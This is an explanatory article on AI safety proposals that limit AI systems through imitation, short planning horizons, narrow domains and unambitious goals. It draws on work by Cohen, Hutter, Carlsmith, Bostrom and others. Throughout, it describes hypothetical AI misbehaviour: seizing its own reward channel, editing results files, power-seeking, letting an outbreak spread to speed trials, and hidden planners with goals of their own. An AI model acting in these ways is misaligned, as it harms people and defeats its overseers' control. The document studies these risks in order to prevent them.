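# Limiting AI capabilities to make dangerous behaviour less likely: imitation, short planning horizons, narrow domains and unambitious goals

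## How AI systems could become dangerous, and four ways to limit them

Some proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, would limit a system's capabilities or goals. Much work in the field tries to give systems good values. These proposals add restrictions in case that work fails, so that a system either cannot carry out a dangerous plan or has nothing to gain from one. Researchers have worked on four limits in particular: training a system only to imitate people, making it plan over short periods, confining it to a narrow domain, and giving it goals that need little power or effort.

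Suppose a health agency asks an AI system to develop a vaccine against a new virus. The system can read papers, design molecules, order experiments from laboratories and spend a budget. A very capable system might carry out this task in dangerous ways, even though the task is benign and a human team doing it would cause no alarm.

### How a system learns what to do

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Given all of the system's earlier actions and what it observed after each, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next action. A chatbot's actions are pieces of text, while the vaccine system's also include orders to a laboratory. Developers have two main ways of producing a policy.

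In imitation learning, developers collect records of what a demonstrator, usually a human, did and adjust the system until it predicts the demonstrator's next action well. A system that learns only this way and then acts on its predictions is an imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) write in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that, if all goes well, events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, is imitation learning on a vast scale, in which the model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote.

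Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrator. Developers attach a number, the reward, to what happens after each action, and training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward. If rewards arrive at steps 1 to m, training pushes up the expected total

V = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m],

where E stands for the average over the ways events might go. The number of steps, m, is the planning horizon. Because the system finds its own ways to a high score, RL can produce better play or better code than its designers could write, and it can also produce things they never wanted.

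Current systems combine the two methods. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as RL agents that their developers keep close to a purely predictive "base policy". Developers do this with a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the system's behaviour departs from the base policy.

Designers can rarely reward exactly what they want. The health agency wants to prevent illness, but within a month it can measure only antibody levels in mice. This measurable substitute is called a proxy reward. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. For example, the system might find a molecule that triggers the antibody test but protects no one, or it might edit the results file. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early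 example in a 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot keeps an internal count of the games it has won. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess.

Omohundro thought that designers could avoid this by stating the goal as what should happen in the world. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) are less hopeful about systems that learn from reward. Reward has to reach the system through some physical process, and a system powerful enough to seize that process could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence, whether or not it did the task. On their view, no designer can close every such loophole, and a reward maximiser that exploits one is maximising reward correctly rather than malfunctioning.

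### The argument for danger

Seizing control of one's own reward is a special case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give a capable agent reason to gain resources and avoid interference. Omohundro argued for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The chess robot, for example, cannot win games while switched off, so plans that keep it on score better. Extra energy, matter and computing time also help it win. The same reasoning applies to most other goals. Omohundro did not think such tendencies were inevitable, writing that they appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

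The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that most of these are ways of keeping or gaining power. Survival is one of them because an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything.

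Instrumental convergence is a claim about goals in general. To get from there to danger, one has to assume several things about a particular system. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in their review *Artificial Intelligence*, review the resulting argument as one of two influential cases for catastrophic risk, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a six-premise version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). What the argument assumes about the system itself fits into five premises:

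1. The system pursues outcomes in the world.
2. It cares about them far enough ahead.
3. More resources always serve its goal.
4. It has the knowledge and abilities to get them.
5. It finds plans its overseers would not have thought of.

If all five hold, the system has a reason to gain power and the means to do it, and its overseers have probably not blocked the route. ("Cares" is shorthand. An outcome matters to a system, in this sense, if it affects how the system ranks its plans.)

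The first two premises go together. Power helps a system bring about results, so a system whose choices do not depend on results has no use for it. Power also takes time to acquire and more time to use. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Breaking into other computers might help in principle, but the deadline would pass first. A two-year vaccine project leaves plenty of time to use a laboratory acquired in the first month. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith calls the time horizon a weak point in the classic argument. That argument often assumes that a system will care about the entire future, but few of the jobs people want done require this.

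The third premise is stronger than it looks because it can apply even to an agent with a modest goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be quite certain that there are 32 or that all of them meet the specification, so it uses spare resources to check repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected value, it never has a reason to stop. The vaccine system could keep testing a finished vaccine in the same way. Bostrom adds that gaining more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to expand or that faces rivals of similar strength.

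The fourth premise is that the system understands enough about the world, and about its own position in it, to see that power is available and what it would be good for, and that it can act on what it sees. The fifth is that we may be able to predict that a system will seek resources without being able to predict how, since it may find methods that, in Bostrom's words, "do not readily occur to us". A list of forbidden actions therefore gives limited protection. For example, vaccine trials reach an answer sooner where infection is common, so a system's plan might let the outbreak grow around the trial sites. An agency that had ruled out theft, fraud and sabotage might never have thought to rule this out.

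Even with all five premises in place, the conclusion does not strictly follow. Carlsmith points out that having some reason to seek power is different from having enough reason, all things considered. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company with even odds of success. She has to weigh the money against life on the run, her dislike of lying, the prospect of prison, and how much she likes her present job. For an AI system with a probability p of success, a bid for power makes sense roughly when

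p × (value of the power − cost of what it takes to get there) − (1 − p) × cost of failing > value of the best honest option.

The classic argument makes this condition easy to satisfy by imagining a system so capable that p is close to 1 and so many routes are open that at least one involves nothing the system avoids. Even a slight preference for more power is then enough to make the system take that route. With a less capable system, the condition may or may not hold, so the argument seems most persuasive about systems far stronger than everyone around them.

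It is also uncertain how far goals converge. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's desires. These biases are weaker than a drive that nearly every agent shares. Developers also do not pick goals at random. Carlsmith, borrowing a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, notes that most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but this does not mean that a particular car will not run. How well training can select for safe goals is an open empirical question, and the four limits are attempts to avoid relying on the answer.

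### Which premise each limit removes

The argument needs all its premises, so a designer who can reliably remove one has blocked it for that system.

| Limit | Premise it targets | What changes for the vaccine system |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5: unforeseen plans | It proposes the experiments that vaccine researchers would have proposed. |
| Short planning horizon | 2: the long view | It picks today's experiment for today's score, and nothing that happens later counts. |
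| Narrow domain | 4: knowledge and abilities | It knows immunology and protein chemistry but nothing about computer networks, finance or persuasion. |
| Unambitious goals | 3: endless use for resources | It stops at the first candidate that passes a set standard, and a second laboratory would gain it nothing. |

None of the four methods directly targets the first premise, because companies want AI systems that can run an experiment or a business, which means systems that bring about results. Imitation comes closest, since training rewards an imitator for matching a person and not for the results of its actions. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), start from the observation that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor imitation. They also say that the claim that most goals call for control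 is most plausible for long-term goals, which is the reason for short planning horizons.

Some of these limits are harder for a designer to impose than others. The designer can partly set a short horizon by choosing which rewards to include in the sum the system maximizes. An unambitious goal has to avoid the paperclip problem, and a small target alone does not do that. Restricting a system to a narrow domain works only if the system does not work out for itself what its developers left out.

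Any of the four can also fail if training produces a different system from the one the designer intended. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to be harmless but counts harm in the distant future, which gives it a very long planning horizon that nobody intended. A network trained only to predict might contain a mesa-optimiser, a part that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. A system that does not satisfy all five premises can still do damage by mistake or because someone uses it to cause harm.

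Carlsmith expects AI development to lead by default to systems with most of these dangerous properties. He also thinks people could probably get a large amount of useful intellectual work from systems that lack one or more of them, including systems that plan only a short way ahead or have little information about their own situation.

### How the limits differ from confinement and from good values

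Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides methods for controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, capability control includes "boxing" (cutting the system's contact with the outside world), arranging incentives so that the system benefits from cooperating, "stunting" its abilities or its information, and "tripwires" that shut it down if a test shows it has crossed a set limit. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes four methods of motivation selection. Designers can write good values in directly, give the system a procedure for working them out, start from a mind that already has good motives and make it more intelligent, or motivate the system to act only on a small scale and within a narrow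 context ("domesticity").

Containment and monitoring, also called boxing and tripwires, do not change a system's goals or abilities. If the system had reason to seek power before, it still does, and safety depends on the containment and monitoring working. Omohundro was pessimistic about this because, he argued, an intelligent system will treat barriers to its goal as problems to solve. The four limits are meant to avoid this problem by ensuring that the system either has no use for anything outside its containment or could not use it. They also require less specification than good values do. If a vaccine system never acts on anything larger than the next experiment, nobody has to specify how it should weigh liberty against public health.

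The four limits fall on both sides of Bostrom's division between controlling a system's capabilities and selecting its motives. A narrow domain is a form of stunting, which controls capabilities, while an unambitious goal is a form of domesticity, which selects motives. Short horizons resemble one of Bostrom's incentive methods, discounting future rewards so heavily that a long-term plan is not worth the risk of detection. But this also changes which outcomes count for the system, and that looks like a choice of motives. Imitation copies a person's range of actions and, with luck, the person's restraint. Carlsmith does not find such mixtures odd, since societies reduce crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks AI safety has paid too much attention to the extremes, where safety depends entirely on motives or entirely on barriers.

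The limits are a mixture of both groups and share the difficulties of each. Stunting has to leave a system weak enough to be safe but strong enough to be worth building, and Bostrom doubts that this level is easy to find. Domesticity, as Danaher observes, requires the system to define a small and contained effect the same way its designers do. For example, a vaccine system told to keep its impact small must count ending an epidemic as acceptable and buying a second laboratory as too much.

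## Copying humans: the argument that imitators are safe

Imitation has the shortest safety argument of the four limits. A system that acts as a particular person would should be about as safe as that person. *Against mimicry*, an early discussion of the idea, says the main advantage of such a copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do".

### What training rewards in an imitator

Write hₜ for everything that came before step t in the records of the demonstrator, aₜ for the demonstrator's actual action at that step, and π for the system's policy. Imitation learning adjusts the system to increase

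log π(a₁ | h₁) + log π(a₂ | h₂) + … + log π(aₙ | hₙ),

which is largest when the system gives high probability to what the demonstrator really did. In a neural network this happens in small steps. Each one feeds in a past situation and shifts the network's parameters slightly, so that the recorded action becomes more probable.

This sum doesn't measure results. Suppose a vaccine researcher in the records repeated an inconclusive test, and the repeat wasted a month. Imitation learning still makes "repeat the test" more probable in that situation, while RL would make it less probable because it earned little reward. If editing the results file earns a high reward, RL strengthens that behaviour once the system tries it. Imitation learning weakens it, because no researcher in the records did it and raising the probability of recorded actions lowers the probability of others.

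A better RL agent gets more reward, while a better imitator behaves more like the demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter attribute the danger to long-term planning agents, which developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

### The argument and its three premises

Cohen and Hutter's paper was online by April 2024 and appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Its central argument has three premises:

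1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, in the sense of leaving everyone else defenceless.
2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so its behaviour will be hard to tell from a human's.

Taking control and then letting humanity die out would both be obviously unlike what a human would do, so an advanced imitator would very probably not do this. Cohen and Hutter think the burden of proof is therefore on anyone who disagrees, and they spend most of their paper rebutting six counterarguments, which usually involve a planner hidden inside the imitator.

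The conclusion covers only a takeover followed by extinction. It leaves open whether an imitator might help a criminal, or take control and rule badly.

### Human weakness and human restraint

No human has ever controlled all of humanity. Critics say this is because nobody has been able to, and that it is weak evidence of what people would do if they could. There are no data on humans who suddenly acquire that much power.

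The argument partly survives this objection, because a faithful copy of a person also has that person's limits. A vaccine researcher who tried to conquer the world would fail, and so would an imitator that wrote the emails she would have written. But this means the imitator is safe because it is weak. Critics accept this but argue that weakness is a poor long-term basis for a safety case.

Defenders of the argument reply that people also hold back. Someone with $10 million will usually invest it and enjoy life rather than take large risks to turn it into $10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, and a good copy would share both habits. One critic thought this too generous and guessed that at least a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without others' consent if they could keep it and spend it. Nobody has had that choice, so history is weak evidence of what people would do,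 although it is good evidence of what they can do. The argument is therefore strongest for an imitator with roughly a human's powers.

### Many copies at high speed

An imitator could become more capable than the people it copies, because its owners can run it faster than a person thinks and make many copies. Cohen proposed doing this in *Just Imitate Humans?*, a discussion he started on the forum LessWrong in 2019. His plan was to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, images and video, and record what they typed in response. A system would learn to respond as the group did, and many fast copies of it might stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI.

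One commenter objected that humans are reasonably harmless only while they have little power compared with others, and expected the copies to become a clique hostile to real people. Another pointed out that the copies would have to plan in circumstances no household had faced, because they could duplicate themselves, would think faster whenever someone added computing power, and could not get a hug. Cohen replied that the lack of hugs was why he wanted to imitate a whole household. That may address loneliness, but not duplication or speed.

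On power, Cohen answered that the operators would stay in charge. They would control everything the copies observed and could reward and punish them using almost no resources, which he thought would let them keep merely human-level minds in check. He imagined as many as seven billion copies, about one to monitor each person on Earth, and compared running them to governing a very large population, which he thought history had shown to be possible. The reply was that no government has done this very robustly and that such power might corrupt the people who held it. Cohen also conceded that the scheme was already close to another kind of catastrophe if the copies were conscious and felt imprisoned.

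The researcher Cole Wyeth defends a related plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). He would train an imitator on a person's behaviour, and perhaps on recordings of brain activity, until it amounted to a running copy of that person's mind. He is confident that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original and would protect them if it became powerful. His readers raised several worries:

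- **Abuse.** Large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and copying minds allows larger differences than ever before.
- **Drift.** A person's values change over ten years, and a fast copy would live through ten years very quickly.
- **Bad originals.** Some people are dangerous already. One reader described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on others.

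Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed. He would also copy a fairly large number of people, more than ten once the technology had been well tested and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few copies turned out badly, the rest would have to work together to enforce norms, as people do now.

That answer works only if the copies differ from one another, so it fits Wyeth's plan better than Cohen's. If one person in a million would accept extinction, seven billion copies drawn from the whole population would include about 7,000 who would, and nearly seven billion others to restrain them. Seven billion copies of one carefully chosen household would probably include none who would accept it. But if the household was badly chosen, every copy would share the flaw and none would restrain the others.

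### How good the imitation has to be

A commenter in the 2019 discussion thought a copy accurate enough to be safe would be much harder to build than a system that was only as capable as a human. Cohen thought the copy could be fairly rough. A small error about human values may be disastrous in a system that pursues its goal as hard as it can, but people "optimize lazily and with common sense", and a copy would too. The copy would have to be an extremely inaccurate imitation of the demonstrator to be indifferent to human life.

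This is plausible for situations like those in the records. But training measures accuracy only in those situations, so an imitator can match a researcher almost perfectly on ten thousand ordinary days without learning anything about how she handles an emergency. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Wyeth makes safety depend on the copy continuing to act like the person in new circumstances and over long periods. He suspects that very large neural networks will not do this by default, though he thinks the problem is closer to ordinary engineering than to philosophy.

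### How small errors grow

An imitator can also create unfamiliar situations for itself. Suppose the vaccine system learned from the records of a laboratory where nobody ever mislabelled a sample. If the system mislabels one, the records contain no example of how the researchers would correct the mistake, so its next action is partly a guess. A bad guess puts it in a situation even less like those in the records.

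Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let ε be the chance that the imitator makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations the demonstrator would reach, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be Tε. In the worst case, one mistake takes the imitator into territory where every later action is also wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 wrong actions. Each step has at most an ε chance of being the first mistake, so the expected total is at most

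ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is no more than T²ε. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the expected number of mistakes. With one mistake per thousand steps (ε = 0.001), the figures are:

| Steps in the task (T) | Expected mistakes if they do not spread (Tε) | Expected mistakes if the imitator never recovers | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 5 | 10 |
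| 1,000 | 1 | about 370 | 1,000 |

An imitator that is 99.9 per cent accurate in testing could spend more than a third of a 1,000-step project doing things the demonstrator would not have done.

How quickly an imitator's errors grow depends on the kind of action. They seem to grow more slowly when the system chooses from a list, as a language model does when it picks the next word. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the training objective can remove the extra error that comes with longer tasks in such cases. The problem is worse for actions that vary continuously, such as the force in a robot's arm. Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that in some of these tasks the error grows exponentially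 with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

One remedy is to show the imitator how the demonstrator would recover from a mistake. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a method called DAgger for doing this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The developers let the imitator act, collect the situations it gets into, ask the demonstrator what to do in each, add the answers to the training data and train again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still treats this as a standard method. In the original tests, DAgger beat earlier approaches at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a human supplied the corrections, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied them. When it is possible to recover from a mistake, this training can lower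 the bound from T²ε to about Tε, which in the 1,000-step example means from 1,000 to about 1.

The imitator has to make its mistakes before anyone corrects them, which is a problem for safety. Mistakes do no harm in a racing game, which restarts after every crash. Cohen and colleagues note that all earlier theory of imitation learning assumed an environment that restarts in this way. Their counterexample is a sales representative who deals with clients by email and cannot restart a relationship after offending someone. Similarly, a vaccine trial cannot undo harm to its volunteers.

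### An imitator that asks before it acts

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator for a world without restarts. It asks for help when it is uncertain, before it does anything. At each step it works as follows:

1. It keeps a collection of models of the demonstrator, each a complete rule for what she might do in any situation. Every model has a weight, which represents how plausible it is.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to her action, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It learns nothing from its own actions.
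3. It ranks the models by weight and takes only the leading ones seriously. A model stays in this group if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any serious model gives it.
5. If the models disagree, these lowest values add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

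Suppose the vaccine system's test animals develop an unexpected fever. The system has two models of the lead researcher, model A with weight 0.8 and model B with weight 0.2, and α is 0.01, so it considers both. It can repeat the test, lower the dose, or go straight to human volunteers.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
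| Lower the dose | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Go to human volunteers | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Ask the researcher | | | 0.30 |

Suppose model A is correct, so the researcher would never go straight to volunteers. An ordinary imitator that averaged the two models by weight would still do so with probability 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The cautious imitator never does, because it rules out any action to which even one serious model gives zero probability. It repeats the test on its own with probability 0.50 and asks the researcher with probability 0.30. When asked, she repeats the test with probability 0.70, as model A predicts, so the overall probability of a repeat is 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.71, close to her own 0.70.

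Asking also reduces the need to ask again. If she repeats the test, model A's weight rises from 0.80 to about 0.85. After about nine answers in similar situations, model B's weight will usually have fallen below 0.01. The imitator then drops model B and follows model A without asking.

Cohen and colleagues ran a larger simulation, in which the demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. A client leaves for good once there is strong evidence that the recommendations do not follow the pattern the client wants. The imitator started with about half a million models and ran for 32,768 steps, with client requests on about 12,300 of them. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, or on roughly 4 per cent of requests, and no client ever left. However, one of the imitator's starting models was exactly right.

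### What the theorem guarantees

The safety guarantee comes from using the lowest probability that any serious model gives an action. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the serious ones, the imitator acting alone never gives an action more probability than she would. Asking her adds a little, because she may choose the same action. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times her own. These factors multiply over time, so the system stays close to the demonstrator only if it asks less and less often.

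Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. Let w be the weight the true model has at the start and |A| the number of available actions. The expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

This number is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the system may never stop asking. They also prove that the true model stays among the serious ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

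Their main theorem concerns any bad event that could happen in the first t steps. If its probability would be p with the demonstrator in charge throughout, then the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model remains among the serious ones is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − c]³, where c = 3 log log(1 + ⅓(t²s/p)^(1/3)).

This bound goes to zero as p does. Unlike earlier results, it does not need to assume a limit on how bad a mistake could be. This makes it well suited to analysing catastrophes, since people take great care to keep the worst outcomes extremely unlikely.

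However, the bound shrinks very slowly as p falls. With three actions, 1,000 steps, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only when p is smaller than about 10 to the power of −8,400,000. In practice, the theorem gives a useful bound only for things the demonstrator would never do, not for things she would do once in a million years. The simulation suggests that the method can work much better than its guarantee, but Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a tighter one is possible. They suggest beginning with a long run of pure demonstration, which would usually raise w and improve every bound.

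The proof also needs several assumptions. The true demonstrator must be exactly one of the models, which Cohen and colleagues accept is unrealistic in many settings. If every model is wrong about emergencies in the same way, their predictions will match and the imitator will not query the demonstrator. The designers must also choose α well below w without knowing w. A smaller α makes the true model more likely to stay in the group, but weakens the other bounds and leads to more queries. Finally, the world must respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A regulator who treats a request differently because it came from a machine would break this condition.

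One way to guarantee a wide enough collection of models is to include every computer program that runs within a set time limit, giving shorter programs more weight. This fully general version is possible in principle but far beyond any real computer, so engineers have built rough substitutes. In 2019, for example, Menda and colleagues trained several imitators and handed control to the demonstrator when the imitators disagreed too much. The combined system was more robust, but the experiments took place in environments that restart, and networks trained on the same data can share a blind spot.

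Asking for help also takes a person's time, which limits the use of fast copies. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter noted that a person called in to guide a very fast imitator could not have seen everything it had seen. Cohen agreed and suggested that the person might review only the last hundred or so actions. He also dropped the idea that the copies could learn new skills from textbooks.

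## Whether an imitator could contain a dangerous planner

Cohen and Hutter's safety argument is about how an imitator behaves, while most objections to it are about how the imitator produces that behaviour. One way for a network to predict a vaccine researcher's actions well is to plan as she does. Critics worry that a planner inside the network could have a goal of its own.

### Why a predictor might learn to plan

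*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on a goal it represents internally. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for network parameters that predict well. If the trained network is itself an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser.

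A mesa-optimiser gets its goal from training, not from a programmer. Training keeps whatever goal led to good scores, and several goals may score equally well. For example, an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. Nobody can tell which from its score until it meets a blue door.

Searching is not always worthwhile. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while the best chess programs search through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training would favour search. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. There are N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations.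 Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and training favours the x that makes this largest. As an illustration, take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x²:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from training, per situation | Bits from the network's own search (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

With ten kinds of situation, training does nearly all the optimisation itself and produces a set of well-tuned habits. With a thousand, training gets better results by producing a system that does its own search. This model of training makes many questionable assumptions, as its inventors say, but it shows why varied tasks favour search.

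Predicting people is a very varied task, and it includes predicting behaviour that results from planning. To predict which of forty experiments a researcher will run, a network may need something close to her own judgement, "complete with internal motives". Machinery that can predict planning can probably also plan, and language models show signs of planning ahead.

So a good imitator probably contains some planning, which is harmless in itself. A copy of the researcher should plan as she does, equally far ahead and with the same scruples. Anyone arguing that the imitator is dangerous has to show that its planner would have a different goal or lack her limits, and that it could act on the difference.

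### Whether a planner inside the network can reach outside it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) discusses a proposal to build an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and supposedly needs no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose what to learn and which lines of thought to follow. Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument about imitators:

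1. Imitating a person means predicting her actions.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to pay attention to and what to think about.
3. Those choices serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve with total control over humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the network that directs attention will notice this and take control.

They reject the last two premises, partly because predicting the next action is a short-term goal. Their main reply is that the choices this part of the network makes in training affect only a calculation that ends in a prediction. It could therefore learn a world model in which its choices affect nothing else. That model fits all of its experience and is simpler than one in which its choices alter a physical computer and, through it, the rest of the world.

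Cohen and Hutter argue that a planner that understands Earth, including the computer it runs on, still needs an additional rule linking each of its possible choices to that computer. The planner has to compare the action it will take with actions it won't, and facts about Earth include only the action it does take. Nothing in training rewards learning the additional rule. This seems right for a part of the system whose only goal is the current prediction, although the claim about simplicity is a theoretical argument, not a measurement.

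Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2023 tweet, writing that a system able to simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do both. Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument adds a second premise, that the reasoning subroutine will discover that controlling humans serves its ends and will then control them. They reject this premise because a planning subroutine only returns a plan. It has to be given a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and something else has to carry out the plan. If the imitator uses the subroutine to predict how a researcher would book a laboratory, it gets a forecast of her emails. The imitator also has no use for a subroutine that plans better than she does.

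This reply refutes the second premise, but the tweet contains only the first, which Cohen and Hutter do not refute. If the network contains the ability to plan, later training might put that ability to another use.

### Copying a person's planning without her limits

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) does not need a separate planner that takes over the imitator. The danger comes from copying the person slightly wrong. His argument has three steps:

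1. A flexible system that favours simple explanations, when trained to copy human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning.
2. It will not learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore plan towards something people do not want, and would then probably have instrumental goals and be dangerous.

People plan over a limited period, and an imitator has to learn that limit in addition to learning how to plan. A vaccine researcher, for example, may plan only as far as the end of her grant. An imitator that learned to plan as she does but missed the limit would have an unlimited planning horizon.

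Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as a claim about simplicity. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a system might model some human actions as optimal and then act optimally itself. They deny that human actions would ever look optimal in the relevant sense. Someone may agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but she doesn't take over the world to make sure the wording is right, as an optimal planner might. They also deny that the system would act optimally even if a few human actions did look optimal. It has to fit all its data, and a theory that people plan perfectly in a few situations and ordinarily in the rest is more complicated than a theory that they always plan ordinarily.

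Data can quickly outweigh simplicity. Suppose an unlimited planner can be described in 20 fewer bits than a limited one. An ideal learner that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit would start by favouring the unlimited planner by about a million to one. Now suppose the researcher goes home at six, which is twice as likely under the limited theory as under the unlimited one. That observation halves the unlimited theory's lead. Twenty such observations make the odds even, and twenty more put the limited theory ahead by about a million to one.

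However, the records can correct the imitator only where the two theories predict different behaviour. If the researcher never had a chance to seize power, an unlimited planner in her place would not have seized it either. It would still have differed in smaller ways, such as hoarding its budget or never taking a holiday, so the records would probably rule out a planner with no limits at all. They would be worse at ruling out one that planned ten years ahead when she planned two.

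In the discussion under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, one reader proposed testing whether a capable second program could tell the imitator's actions from the person's. If it could not, the imitator could not be taking over the laboratory, because the second program would notice. Krueger doubted that anyone would achieve such close imitation in time, and said he was talking about systems people might actually build in the coming decades. He also gave several reasons he might be wrong, including that small imitation errors may be harmless and that designers could restrict the system to models that do not plan.

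Current systems provide some evidence against his argument. In 2025, a commenter on the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* noted that today's AI looks human-like, or like "multitudes of humans", and not like a ruthless optimiser. The commenter thought earlier pessimists had predicted this wrongly. This resemblance to humans counts against the idea that systems trained on human data readily become unlimited planners, although a planner hiding its goal would look human too.

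### Simulated beings who influence the predictor

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published a much stranger argument that also relies on simplicity. It concerns an ideal predictor that tries every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and favours short ones, much as the fully general version of the cautious imitator does.

Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. These beings could suspect that a predictor somewhere is running their universe as a possible explanation of its data. With some luck, they could make their universe output a record of human behaviour, then insert a false prediction when it would help them. If the predictor gave this explanation enough weight, it would make the false prediction, which might lead to an AI that served the beings.

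Cohen and Hutter accept that such an explanation is coherent but deny that it would get much weight. The beings would have to choose which world to imitate and where in that world the data came from. A direct explanation of the data has to specify the same things, so adding the beings only makes it longer. They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe that something similar was producing our own experiences.

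Christiano defended the argument in the comments on Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). He argued that relying on luck lengthens the explanation only slightly. If a civilisation has only a 1 per cent chance of deciding to attempt the scheme, this adds about 7 bits. Cohen objected that the beings could not know how their universe's output was read. He gave the example of a simple machine with 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings. That makes 3⁸⁰ combinations, and intelligence does not help with a blind guess. Christiano answered that the beings could write their message in many places at once. He thought a message in places chosen to be easy to read would need a shorter explanation than the recordings of one arbitrary camera on Earth.

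They did not settle this. Cole Wyeth, once a sceptic, writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that he now finds the argument somewhat more convincing. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* even accepts the consequence that Cohen and Hutter consider absurd, and describes a predictor that concludes it is probably in a simulation. However, all of this concerns a predictor that could simulate entire universes. Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will eventually build, and it seems to be the least pressing of the six.

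### A planner that imitates well in order to survive training

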